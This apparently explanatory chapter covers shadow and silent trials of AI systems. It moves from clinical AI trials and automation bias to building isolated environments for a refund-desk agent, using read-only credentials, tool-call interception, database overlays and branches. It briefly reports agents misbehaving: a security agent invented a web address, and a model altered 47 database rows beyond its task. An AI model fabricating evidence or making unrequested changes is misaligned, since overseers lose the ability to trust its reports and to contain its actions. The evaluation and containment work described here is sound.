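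These warnings affect the comparison between the clinicians and the system. Suppose 100 patients in a trial have a dangerous condition, which later follow-up confirms. The clinicians would find 80 of them without help. The system flags 85, including 12 that the clinicians would have missed. A reviewer warns the clinicians about those 12, and they then diagnose them correctly.

| How the trial handles the 12 patients | Found by clinicians | Flagged by system |
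|---|---|---|
| Nobody warns the clinicians | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Reviewer warns them, and the final diagnosis counts | 92 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Reviewer warns them, and the analysis drops the 12 patients | 80 of 88 (91%) | 73 of 88 (83%) |
| Reviewer warns them, and the first diagnosis counts | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The second and third methods make the system look worse than the clinicians because its warnings were right. To avoid this, the trial has to record the clinician's own diagnosis before the system gives any warning and use that diagnosis for the comparison.

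Having a reviewer wait for staff to decide before passing on the AI's warning works less well when there is no single moment of diagnosis. A sepsis model is useful in the hours before staff notice that a patient is getting worse, so the reviewer has to pass on its warning before then. If the warning leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. Clinicians who receive a few warnings may also become more careful with their other patients. Once the system has changed some patients' treatment, the trial no longer shows how all the patients would have fared without it.

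Hospitals have no formal guidelines on when to break the silence of a trial to warn of a danger, so they have to write their own rule. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), a commentary on trials of AI that acts by itself, argues that ethical guidance is enforceable only when the protocol sets thresholds and actions in advance. For a silent trial, the protocol could state which dangers justify a warning, who reviews them and how soon, and whom the reviewer must tell. Setting these rules in advance also stops researchers from deciding case by case, when they may already know which choice would make their system look better.

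Ethics committees may not always ask for such a rule. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), silent studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, though the committee must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device. The Greater Manchester trial was run as a service evaluation, so it needed no formal ethical approval.

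The refund desk needs a rule too. A customer may write that a heated jacket burned her, and a busy worker may refund her without reporting the fault. If the agent's log shows that it tried to alert the product safety team, the retailer shouldn't leave that entry unread until the end of the month.

### Whether silent trials should be mandatory

Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to be mandatory when adopting AI in medicine. They carry little risk for patients, and the Toronto trial caught a fault that would have made the model useless in a clinic. A voluntary test is also easy to drop when a project is late, as Canada's payroll managers did with the Phoenix pilot.

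A mandate to run silent trials would be harder on small hospitals. Kwong and colleagues advise that a silent trial needs enough patients to produce results in a reasonable time, and researchers who can assess the model, but a small clinic may have neither. Until there are guidelines, a hospital could also satisfy a mandate by calculating an AUC from its existing records, which would prove very little.

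Silent trials test a model's predictions, but they can't show whether it helps patients, who benefit only if their care changes. Joshi and colleagues point out that AUC, a measure of how well a model predicts, doesn't show what happens when a hospital acts on the predictions. A model may correctly identify patients whom doctors are already treating or whom no treatment would help. Doctors may also ignore the model or trust it too much, which researchers can study only by letting doctors see its advice.

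Some evidence suggests that this gap is common. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020) reviewed 44 studies of models that hospitals had put into use. Of the 32 studies that measured patients' outcomes, 22 found an improvement and 10 did not. But these counts don't separate models that had passed a silent trial from those that skipped one.

 

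There seems to be no published case of a system that did well in a silent trial and then failed to improve outcomes in a randomised one. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) describes the closest case, the LungIMPACT trial, though it is unclear whether the software had first been tested in a silent trial. LungIMPACT tested the same use of AI that Greater Manchester was preparing for, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The researchers switched this prioritisation on or off at random each day and analysed 93,326 X-rays.

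Patients who had a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray, waited a median of 53 days whether prioritisation was on or off. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. This may be because reading an X-ray sooner doesn't help much if the patient then waits just as long for a CT scan. A silent trial could have measured the software's accuracy perfectly without revealing this problem, because the delay came from a part of the hospital that the software didn't affect.

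Joshi and colleagues nevertheless recommend silent trials as a step before randomised trials. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018) justifies such a step on practical grounds, because there are far too many prediction models to put each one through a large randomised trial. A silent trial can eliminate those that don't work on a hospital's own patients. It makes sense to require one before a model affects anyone's care, provided regulators don't accept a good result as proof that patients will benefit.

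## Whether workers should see the agent's suggestions

A hospital that hides a model's output from doctors can't learn how they would use it, but showing them the output may change the decisions that the trial compares it with. The refund desk faces the same choice. If the worker in the jacket case had seen the agent's proposal to escalate, they might have pointed out the clause on faulty goods or escalated the request too.

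### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the pull that a value seen first has on a later judgement, even when the value is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who had seen the number 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice against better evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

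Two older experiments, neither using a language model, measured how strongly such effects influence professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

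| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, but there were only five of them. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to the right suggestions helping the radiologists.

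*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, but both experiments suggest that a retailer should worry most about the temporary staff it hires for January returns.

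Who answers first also matters. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most of the dogs, and nearly everyone agreed that they were absent.

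The influence is clearer around the threshold for the AI's flags, which it raised for any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and only 20% of those just below it. Among those who committed to their own answers first, the figures were 40% and 25%. Findings just above and just below the threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so the bigger jump in the first group suggests that the flag itself swayed people. The effect came mostly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health.

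### How seeing the answer inflates agreement

Suppose the retailer also has a harder queue of 1,000 warranty claims, where workers who decide alone agree with the agent 80% of the time. If workers see the agent's answer first and switch to it in 40% of the 200 cases where they would have disagreed, another 80 decisions match. Agreement rises to 88%, although the agent is unchanged.

Let *a* be the agreement rate when workers decide alone, and *s* the share of cases where they would have disagreed but switch to the agent's answer after seeing it. The agreement rate when workers see the suggestions is then *a* + *s*(1 − *a*), assuming nobody moves away from the agent's answer. A manager who knows only that this rate is 88% can't tell whether the agent matched 80% of independent decisions and workers switched 40% of the time, or it matched 70% and they switched 60% of the time.

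Showing workers the suggestions also shrinks the measured differences between agents. If workers switch to the agent's suggestion in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed, agents that match 80% and 90% of independent decisions would score 88% and 94%, so a ten-point gap becomes six.

The higher agreement rate also doesn't show whether customers got better decisions. Suppose the agent was right in half of the 200 disagreements and the workers were right in the other half. If workers switch equally often in both halves, they correct 40 of their own mistakes and adopt 40 of the agent's, for no net gain. If they switch in 60 of the cases where the agent is right and 20 where it is wrong, customers get 40 more correct decisions. Agreement is 88% either way. In both cases, the agent's suggestions also changed the decisions for 80 customers, so a visible shadow is riskier for customers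 than a silent one.

Real people may switch more often than 40% of the time. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, for example by the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who did not see the suggestions from GPT-4, an older language model, chose 40% of the labels it suggested for the main set of 200 quotations. Other workers, who saw the suggestions, chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. In the formula above, that is a switch rate of 68% to 78%.

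GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 against labels from people working alone to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotations labeled as basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a health department's view of what persuades people. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators judged whether chatbots' replies showed social bias, and their majority label matched a language model's on 79% of items. They then went back to the disagreements, read the model's label and its reasons, and said whether they found the label acceptable. Counting the labels they accepted, agreement rose to 97%, a figure the paper warns against treating as an independent measure. The annotators were paid strangers doing a subjective task, and people who know the work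 may be harder to sway. Even so, seeing the machine's answer can inflate agreement in any check.

The evidence on doctors is mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a live trial that physicians had adopted a chatbot's content. An analysis that tried to distinguish the notes of assisted and unassisted physicians did little better than chance. This suggests that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but comparing whole notes could easily miss a few changed decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified had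 tested this directly.

A language model can also anchor on a person's answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss difficult cases with them. In one arm of the trial, the physicians entered their own answers along with the case, and the model had instructions to do its own analysis before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it received only the case.

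The researchers made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the gap is very large. The refund desk's agent therefore has to receive its copy of the request before the worker has written anything on it, because telling the agent to ignore the worker's notes isn't enough. Otherwise the measured agreement will be too high, even if workers never see the agent's suggestions.

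### An AI companion in a security operations centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months at a university's security operations centre, which watches the network for intrusions. Analysts at such centres spend much of their day on alerts that turn out to be harmless. Two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts, and the team built an agent to help. The agent read an alert, searched the centre's logs and outside databases, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could only read data, so it couldn't close a ticket or disable an account.

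Six analysts used the agent on the 108 tickets that the researchers studied. They saw each draft and could paste as much of it as they liked into the report they filed, so the arrangement was somewhere between a shadow run with visible suggestions and one in which workers approve the agent's drafts.

| What the analyst kept | Share of tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the agent's text | 91% |
| Its recommendation | 69% |
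| Its verdict (harmless, uncertain or malicious) | 67% |

Banstola and colleagues say the 67% can't be read as the agent's accuracy, because the analysts "were influenced by its reasoning" and so weren't independent judges. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and may have avoided the ones they expected it to handle badly.

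The 36 tickets with different verdicts are still informative. In 29 of them, either the agent or the analyst was merely uncertain. In the other seven, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. But if an analyst wrongly accepted the agent's verdict, that ticket is among the 72 matches, and comparing verdicts can't reveal the mistake.

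### What a visible shadow can teach

The same analysts taught the researchers things that a silent shadow would probably have missed, because its log would have recorded disagreements but not the reasons for them. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of tunnel, which lets people reach their own device from outside. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but no database available to the agent contained that fact.

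Analysts also corrected the agent as they worked. On 12 tickets, they added a device, a user or other evidence that its searches had missed. Once, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst caught the fabrication by asking where the address had come from. Koch and Wellbrock hoped shadow mode would expose this hidden work.

The biggest discovery was that analysts couldn't easily check the agent's work. At first the agent reported its search results as text, and analysts couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source, and over the last four weeks of the deployment analysts used the agent on 47.9% of all tickets. Other changes during that time, including a new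 report layout, may have contributed. In a silent shadow, workers don't see the agent's output, so they can't report that it is hard to check.

An organisation that plans to have people work with the agent has to test them together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, the model scored 87% by itself, and physicians using the model scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the physician or the model gave the first opinion. The difference between 82% and 85% was too small to rule out chance. A shadow run that hid the model's answers from the physicians could have produced the 75% and the 87%, but nobody could have calculated from those two scores how physicians would do with the model's help. They might have done better than either alone, or no better than physicians without the model.

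Showing workers the agent's suggestions is hard to undo, though. One of the security analysts told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Someone who works that way can no longer make independent decisions to compare with the agent's, which is a good reason to run the agent silently first.

### Choosing when to reveal the answer

An organisation can get some of the benefits of both by controlling when workers see the agent's answer.

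| Design | When the worker sees the answer | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully silent | Never during the trial | Measuring agreement with independent decisions | Workers can't correct or explain |
| Reveal after the worker commits | After recording a decision | Getting workers' comments along with an independent answer | Workers may get careless with the first answer or learn the agent's habits |
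| Random reveal | Before deciding, on a random share of cases | Measuring how far the agent sways workers | Needs more cases, and habits carry over |

The fully silent design is the simplest. Bramley and colleagues credit it with removing the risk of automation bias from their chest X-ray trial.

If the refund desk shows workers the agent's suggestion after they decide, the ticketing system has to save a permanent record of each worker's first decision before the suggestion appears. A worker who enters an $80 refund might then see that the agent suggested "escalate", and can either keep the refund or change it. The retailer should let the changed decision take effect, since it can't reasonably ask staff to send an answer they now think is wrong. But it must calculate the agreement rate from the first decisions only.

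How much workers' first and final decisions differ will depend on the task. The veterinary radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged tissue images both alone and with an AI's estimate. When they had the AI's estimate, they gave only slightly more weight to their own unaided estimates than to the AI's. Their answers moved towards the AI's whether or not that made them more accurate, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

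Committing to an answer first may also take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, but their participants' speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered before the model took 92 seconds longer per case than those who answered after it. If the refund desk lost 30 seconds on each of its 10,000 monthly requests, it would lose 83 hours a month.

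In a random reveal, software randomly chooses, for each case, whether the worker sees the agent's answer before deciding. Suppose workers on the warranty queue see the answer on 500 claims and don't see it on another 500. They agree with the agent on 440 claims in the first group (88%) and 400 in the second (80%). The 80% is the agreement rate without the agent's influence, and the eight-point difference measures that influence. With so few claims, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 12.5 points.

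The same data can separate automation bias from helpful persuasion once someone has judged which answers were right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. On the warranty queue, some workers would make the same mistake without seeing the agent's suggestion. The retailer should therefore take the claims where the agent was wrong, measure how often workers gave the same wrong answer in each half, and subtract the hidden half's rate from the visible half's.

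A worker who sees the agent's answer on half the claims will soon be able to guess it on the others. To limit this, the retailer can randomise by worker, as Penda Health did with its clinicians, or by day, as the LungIMPACT trial did with its X-ray software. Randomising by worker needs many more people, because one unusually stubborn or trusting worker can skew the results of a small group. If the retailer randomises by day, workers can still remember what they saw on earlier days.

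The refund desk could sensibly start with a silent month to measure independent agreement. If it expects workers to keep using the agent's suggestions after launch, it could follow with a random reveal. If it expects the agent to act alone, it could instead ask a few experienced workers to comment on the agent's answers after committing to their own.

### Telling the workers

Workers can be told about the trial even if they can't see the agent's suggestions. They may care more about the trial than about any single suggestion, because the trial compares them with a system that could take over part of their work.

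In some places the employer has to tell workers about the trial. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to inform people before using their data for a new purpose, and a log of who decided what is data about the staff. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their performance, as this kind of log probably could. Where no such law applies, the retailer still needs workers to help explain their disagreements with the agent, and will find it harder to get that help if they discover the trial by accident.

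People sometimes behave differently because they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This could distort the comparison on the refund desk. Workers may check each request more carefully than usual, which would hold the agent to a higher standard than in an ordinary month. They may write fewer notes, giving the agent less information. They may also follow the policy more strictly and stop making goodwill payments. If those payments accounted for 100 of the 800 disagreements, agreement would rise from 92% to 93% without any change in the agent, and customers would lose the payments.

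The security study can't show how strong such effects are. Its researchers got consent from everyone at the centre, made the agent optional and designed it to leave decisions to the analysts. Analysts helped to improve it, and some wrote their own instructions for it. Workers who expect an agent to replace them have much less reason to help improve it.

The retailer can look for these changes in its own records by comparing how often each team refuses refunds, how long a request takes and how much workers write in their notes in the weeks before and after the announcement. To help separate the effect of the news from that of the season, it could announce the trial to one team a month before another, and start the agent on each team's requests only after that team's announcement. This works only until the second team hears about the trial from the first.

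The employer's promises about the logs may matter as much as the announcement. At the security centre, only the researchers, not the analysts' managers, could read the records of how analysts used the agent. A retailer running its own trial has no outside researchers to hold the logs, but it can remove workers' names before managers see the results and promise not to use the comparison in anyone's appraisal. It can't honestly promise that the trial won't affect workers' jobs if the trial is partly meant to decide what happens to those jobs.

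## Building a shadow environment without side effects

Nothing the agent does during the trial may reach a customer, whether or not workers see its output. This is easy to arrange for a classifier such as the Toronto kidney model, whose only output is a score that researchers can hide. An agent on the refund desk has to call tools before it can decide anything, and each result affects its next step. If the retailer blocks every call, the agent can't find the order, but allowing them all would let it pay out real money.

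The retailer therefore has to build an environment where the agent can read real records but can't change them. Suppose a customer with a $15 store credit balance returns a $60 pair of boots and wants store credit for them. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, adds $60, checks that the balance is now $75 and emails her the new figure. Adding the credit and sending the email are both side effects, and the balance check between them will fail unless the credit appears to have gone through.

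### Sorting the tools

The retailer starts by listing every tool the agent can call and sorting the tools by what they change.

| Tool | Type | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Check store credit | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Add a note to an order | Reversible write | Yes, by deleting the note |
| Add store credit | Reversible write | Yes, until the customer spends it |
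| Refund a card | Irreversible write | No, the money has left |
| Email a customer | Irreversible write | No |

Some tools, such as escalation, are harder to classify. The retailer can withdraw a request that the agent has escalated, but the supervisor has already spent ten minutes reading it.

The list also has to include any further changes that a tool sets off. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which a command adds 200 customers to a database. In one version, the same command also sets off a trigger (an instruction stored in the database that runs automatically when data change), which updates an unrelated table. To catch this, the paper's system runs the command provisionally, compares the tables before and after, and cancels the changes if they don't match what someone approved. The retailer could test each of its write tools this way before the trial. It should use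 a copy of the database with no outside connections, because cancelling a change doesn't recall an email that has already been sent.

A shadow run has to intercept all of the agent's writes, even those that could be undone afterwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents in ordinary use that carries out reversible actions at once, reverses them if the task fails, and holds back irreversible ones until the task is complete. In a shadow run, this approach would let people outside the system see the reversible actions before they were undone. On the refund desk, the customer could see $75 in her account and spend it.

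Classifying the tools is still useful because it determines how the software should answer each call. Mistakes can be serious in a system like Atomix. In one experiment, Atomix should have held back 500 emails. It held back all of them when its settings correctly marked email as irreversible, but sent 300 when the settings were wrong. The retailer should therefore have its software block any unclassified tool.

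### Credentials and interception

Next, the retailer gives the agent its own account, with read-only access to the records it needs. The databases will then reject the agent's writes even if another safeguard fails. Koch and Wellbrock advise against running an agent through a shared or employee account, and recommend credentials that the organisation can revoke. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. With a separate account, the retailer knows that any change to live records under the agent's name is a fault.

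Some outside services issue only keys that allow both reading and writing. In that case, the software that intercepts the agent's calls should hold the key, so the agent can't use the service directly.

A shadow environment intercepts the agent's actions at the *tool boundary*, the point where the program running the agent passes a request to other software. By then the request specifies a tool, an amount and a recipient, but it has not been carried out. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces the usual function for calling tools with a wrapper, which records the tool's name, its arguments, the task and the agent's permissions before passing the call on. The system changes files in a private version of the workspace and holds outward actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It releases them only if the whole task passes its checks. A shadow run needs the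 same parts except the release step, which the retailer should remove from the program so that nobody can switch it on by mistake.

Cordon protects only against side effects from calls that go through its wrapper. If a call uses a tool whose effects Cordon can't determine, Cordon either rejects the call or records a breach. A shadow run should always reject such calls, because recording a breach doesn't reverse a payment that has already been made.

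For the boots, the log might record that at 2:01 p.m. the agent asked to add $60 of store credit to a particular customer's account for a particular order. It should also include what the agent had read beforehand and the reply it received. Without the reply, a reviewer can't tell whether a strange next step was the agent's mistake or a reaction to the artificial environment.

### Four ways to answer a write

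When the agent tries to add the credit, the software has to do something else, and that choice affects everything the agent does afterwards.

| How the software answers | Balance the agent then finds | What probably happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the run | None, because the run is over | Nothing |
| Returns a fixed success message | $15 | The agent tries again or escalates |
| Writes to a private overlay on live data | $75 | The agent emails the customer |
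| Writes to a copy of the database | $75 | The agent emails the customer |

Stopping the run is the safest and easiest option. It is enough if the retailer only wants to compare the decision and the amount, but the log won't contain the email, so nobody can check whether the agent would have told the customer the right balance. And if the agent writes a note on the order before deciding, the run ends at the note, so there is no decision to compare.

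A fixed success message lets the run continue, but it can cause errors that wouldn't occur in real use. The agent reads that it has added the credit, checks the balance and still finds $15. It may then add another $60, report a fault in the payment system or tell the customer that her refund has failed. An agent that never checks the balance would avoid these errors, so it would look better than a more careful agent.

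Fixed messages work better for actions that the agent can't easily check. When Atomix holds back an email, it returns a message that the email is queued, which is true and consistent with an empty sent folder. The retailer's real email tool may instead return a message that the email has been sent, in which case the agent might behave a little differently after launch.

### Overlays on live data

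An overlay keeps the agent's changes in a private layer and combines them with the real data whenever the agent reads. Roy and Hölzel (2026), in *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, built one for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. It splits each table into two and adds a *view*, a stored query that programs can use as if it were a table:

1. The base table holds the real data, including the customer's balance of $15.
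2. When the agent changes the balance to $75, a trigger sends the new row to a separate changes table, labelled with the number of the agent's session.
3. When the agent checks the balance, the view combines the two tables and returns $75.
4. Everyone else still sees $15, and the retailer can discard the agent's changes after the run.

Roy and Hölzel added the overlay to Plane, an open-source project management program, with about 250 lines of code, and used about 540 more to record the sessions. The view takes the original table's name, so the application's ordinary operations also go through it. Installing the overlay on a live system therefore changes the database that staff depend on, so the retailer should test it elsewhere first.

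The changes table also makes it easy to see everything the agent would have done. Roy and Hölzel compare it with the changes in a reference session that carries out the same task correctly. Their structural score is:

matched rows ÷ (matched rows + missing rows + extra rows)

If the correct refund changes three rows, and the agent changes those three and two others, it scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 47 rows it should not have changed. Someone who checked only whether it had finished the requested work could easily have missed this.

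Unclear tool descriptions can also lower an agent's scores. Plane's tools referred to a "work item" where the instructions said "issue", and some models stopped because they couldn't find the right tool. After Roy and Hölzel added the word "issue" to the tool descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.98 and GPT-4.1's from 0.32 to 0.79. These results come from only 20 tasks in one application, but they suggest that the retailer should check its tool descriptions before attributing low scores to the agent.

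Agents that work with files need a similar overlay. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, which copies a file only when the agent first changes it. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker that hides the original in the agent's private view.

A database overlay is not enough if the agent also reads information stored elsewhere. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that programs keep temporary copies of data in memory, so an agent with a private database may still read old values. If the refund desk's software keeps the $15 balance in memory for ten minutes, the agent will see $15 during that time even if the overlay works perfectly.

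### Copied databases

The retailer can give the agent its own copy of the database instead of laying changes over live data. A full copy for every request would be slow and take up too much space. Newer systems create a *branch*, which shares its data with the original and copies only the parts that change. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) found that another branch of a 3.6 GB database added 0.11 MB of storage, compared with about 3.7 GB for a full copy.

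*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and undid changes 50 times more often. Current products don't always handle this kind of use well. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five demanding workloads, and none completed all five within two hours each. Neon read data quickly but took 25 times longer to create a branch than Dolt, another branching database. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

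The refund desk is much less demanding. If 10,000 requests arrive over 176 working hours, the desk receives about 57 an hour. An agent that takes two minutes per request needs about two branches at a time on average. But if each branch stays open until the worker decides, 38 minutes later, the desk needs about 36, and Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 in Ang and colleagues' tests. The retailer should therefore save the agent's changes and close the branch as soon as the run ends. PostgreSQL's built-in cloning method is less suitable because it requires everyone to disconnect from the original database during the copy.

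The measured costs of isolation are mostly small.

| Source | What the system isolates | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Tool calls | Microseconds per call |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool calls and files | 22% to 23% of running time, excluding waits for approval |
| Wang and Zheng | Files | Less than 0.35 milliseconds to create a branch |
| *CUA-Sandbox* | A 3.6 GB database | 0.054 seconds to create a branch, against 4.772 for a full copy |

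These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they don't show which system is best. Cordon's overhead looks high partly because its average task took less than a minute. With a person approving every risky action, that average rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, but a shadow run has no approvals to wait for. For an agent that takes two minutes to process a refund, spending even five seconds copying a database would hardly matter, though the storage for the copy might.

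A copy can also hide problems that a shadow run is meant to find. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a test database that ran an older version of the software than the live one. The test database also didn't reproduce deadlocks, in which two operations each wait for the other to finish, because these appeared only when many users were active at once. The retailer could let the agent read from live systems for some requests and from a branch for the rest, and compare how often its calls fail in each case.

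### Imitated tools

The retailer can't overlay or copy a database that belongs to someone else. If the customer had wanted her $60 back on her card, the payment company would hold the record of the refund. The retailer therefore needs a simulated version of that company's tool that accepts the refund request, stores it, and includes it if the agent later requests a list of refunds.

A programmer can hand-code imitations of a few tools with predictable replies, and a language model can make up the replies for others. ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, used a language model this way so that researchers could test agents with tools that nobody had built. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describes the same choice for test environments in general, where those built from explicit rules are more reliable and those generated by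 a model can cover many more situations.

When a model imitates a tool, its replies have to be consistent with each other. A record that the agent reads twice must not change unless something has happened in between. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the bank Nubank intercepts an agent's tool calls during tests with simulated customers and returns invented results. They warn that these tests don't check the bank's real systems. On the refund desk, an imitated payment tool might accept a refund to a card that the real payment company would reject because the account is closed.

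The log should mark every step that follows an invented reply. If the agent handles a refund well up to that point and badly afterwards, the imitation may be at fault. For the refund desk, a hand-coded imitation of the payment tool is probably best, because the tool gives few different replies and a programmer can copy them from the payment company's documentation.

### Reads that change something

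Even a tool that the retailer has classified as a read can have side effects.

When the agent opens a customer's message, it may mark the message as read. A worker who looks only at unread messages will then miss it, and the customer may wait days for an answer. The agent should read a copy of the mailbox or use a setting that leaves messages marked as unread.

Outside services often limit how often a company can query them. Suppose a delivery company allows a retailer 600 parcel searches an hour and the retailer's workers use 400. If the agent searches four times for each of the 57 requests it handles in that hour, it adds 228 searches, for a total of 628. The delivery company may then refuse some of the workers' searches. The agent needs a separate allowance, or the retailer needs to set a lower limit on the agent's searches.

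Some programs lock a record when anyone opens it for editing, so that two people can't change it at once. If the agent opens an order this way, a worker who needs it has to wait. Holding changes back, as Chen and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this by itself, because the live record locks as soon as the agent opens it. The retailer should have the agent fetch orders through a method that doesn't lock them.

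Web addresses are riskier still, because opening a link in an email can confirm a booking, cancel a subscription or approve a request. It also gives the website's owner the full address, including any name or order number in it. Even a web search for a customer's name reveals to the search company that someone is interested in her. Cordon blocks commands from using the network by default and lets tools that need it reach only approved sites. The retailer should do the same and leave links in customers' messages unopened.

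### Privacy of the logs

A complete log of the trial contains customers' names, addresses, complaints and purchases, as well as each worker's decisions. It may be more sensitive than any of the systems it draws on because it combines their data. If an outside company runs the language model, that company also receives some of the data.

The Canadian guidance on keeping raw values only where necessary helps, but reviewers need some of those values to understand a disagreement. The retailer can replace names and addresses with invented ones and use the same replacement everywhere a person appears. The agent still needs enough information to do its job. If it must verify a customer's identity, it will fail when her name is "Anna Smith" in the order and "Customer 417" in her message.

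Copies of the database need the same protection as the original. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a programming system that tests software on branches of real data. Each branch inherits the original's rules about who can see which fields, and the system discards it after the test. The retailer should also set a date for deleting the shadow logs. Otherwise, when a customer asks it to erase her data, it may delete her records from the order database but leave them in the logs.

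### When the agent opens the case

Suppose the request about the boots arrives at 2:00 p.m. and the worker adds the $60 credit at 2:30. If the agent doesn't start until 2:45, it will find a balance of $75 and a note about the refund. It may copy the worker's decision, which counts as agreement, or conclude that no refund is due, which counts as disagreement, but neither result shows what it would have decided alone.

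An overlay on live data doesn't prevent this, because it hides the agent's changes from the workers but not the workers' changes from the agent. A branch does if the retailer creates it before the worker acts. Some databases can also create a branch from an earlier state, so an agent that starts at 2:45 could still work with the records as they were at 2:00.

The best time to freeze the agent's copy of the records is probably when the worker opens the request. If the customer sends a photograph at 2:20 and the worker opens the request at 2:25, both the worker and the agent can use the photograph. Records outside the database need the same cutoff, because the worker's reply in the sent folder reveals the decision as clearly as the updated balance does.

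The retailer can check for leaks by comparing agreement rates on requests the agent started before and after the worker finished. Suppose the agent started after the worker had finished on 1,000 of the 10,000 requests and agreed with the worker on 980 of them, or 98%. On the other 9,000, it agreed on 8,220, or 91.3%. The overall rate is still 92%, which hides the gap. The agent may have seen the workers' answers, but workers may also have finished those 1,000 requests quickly because they were easy. To find out, the retailer can restore the records to their earlier state and run the agent on the same 1,000 requests again, which would cost $120 at 12 cents each.

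### Testing the isolation

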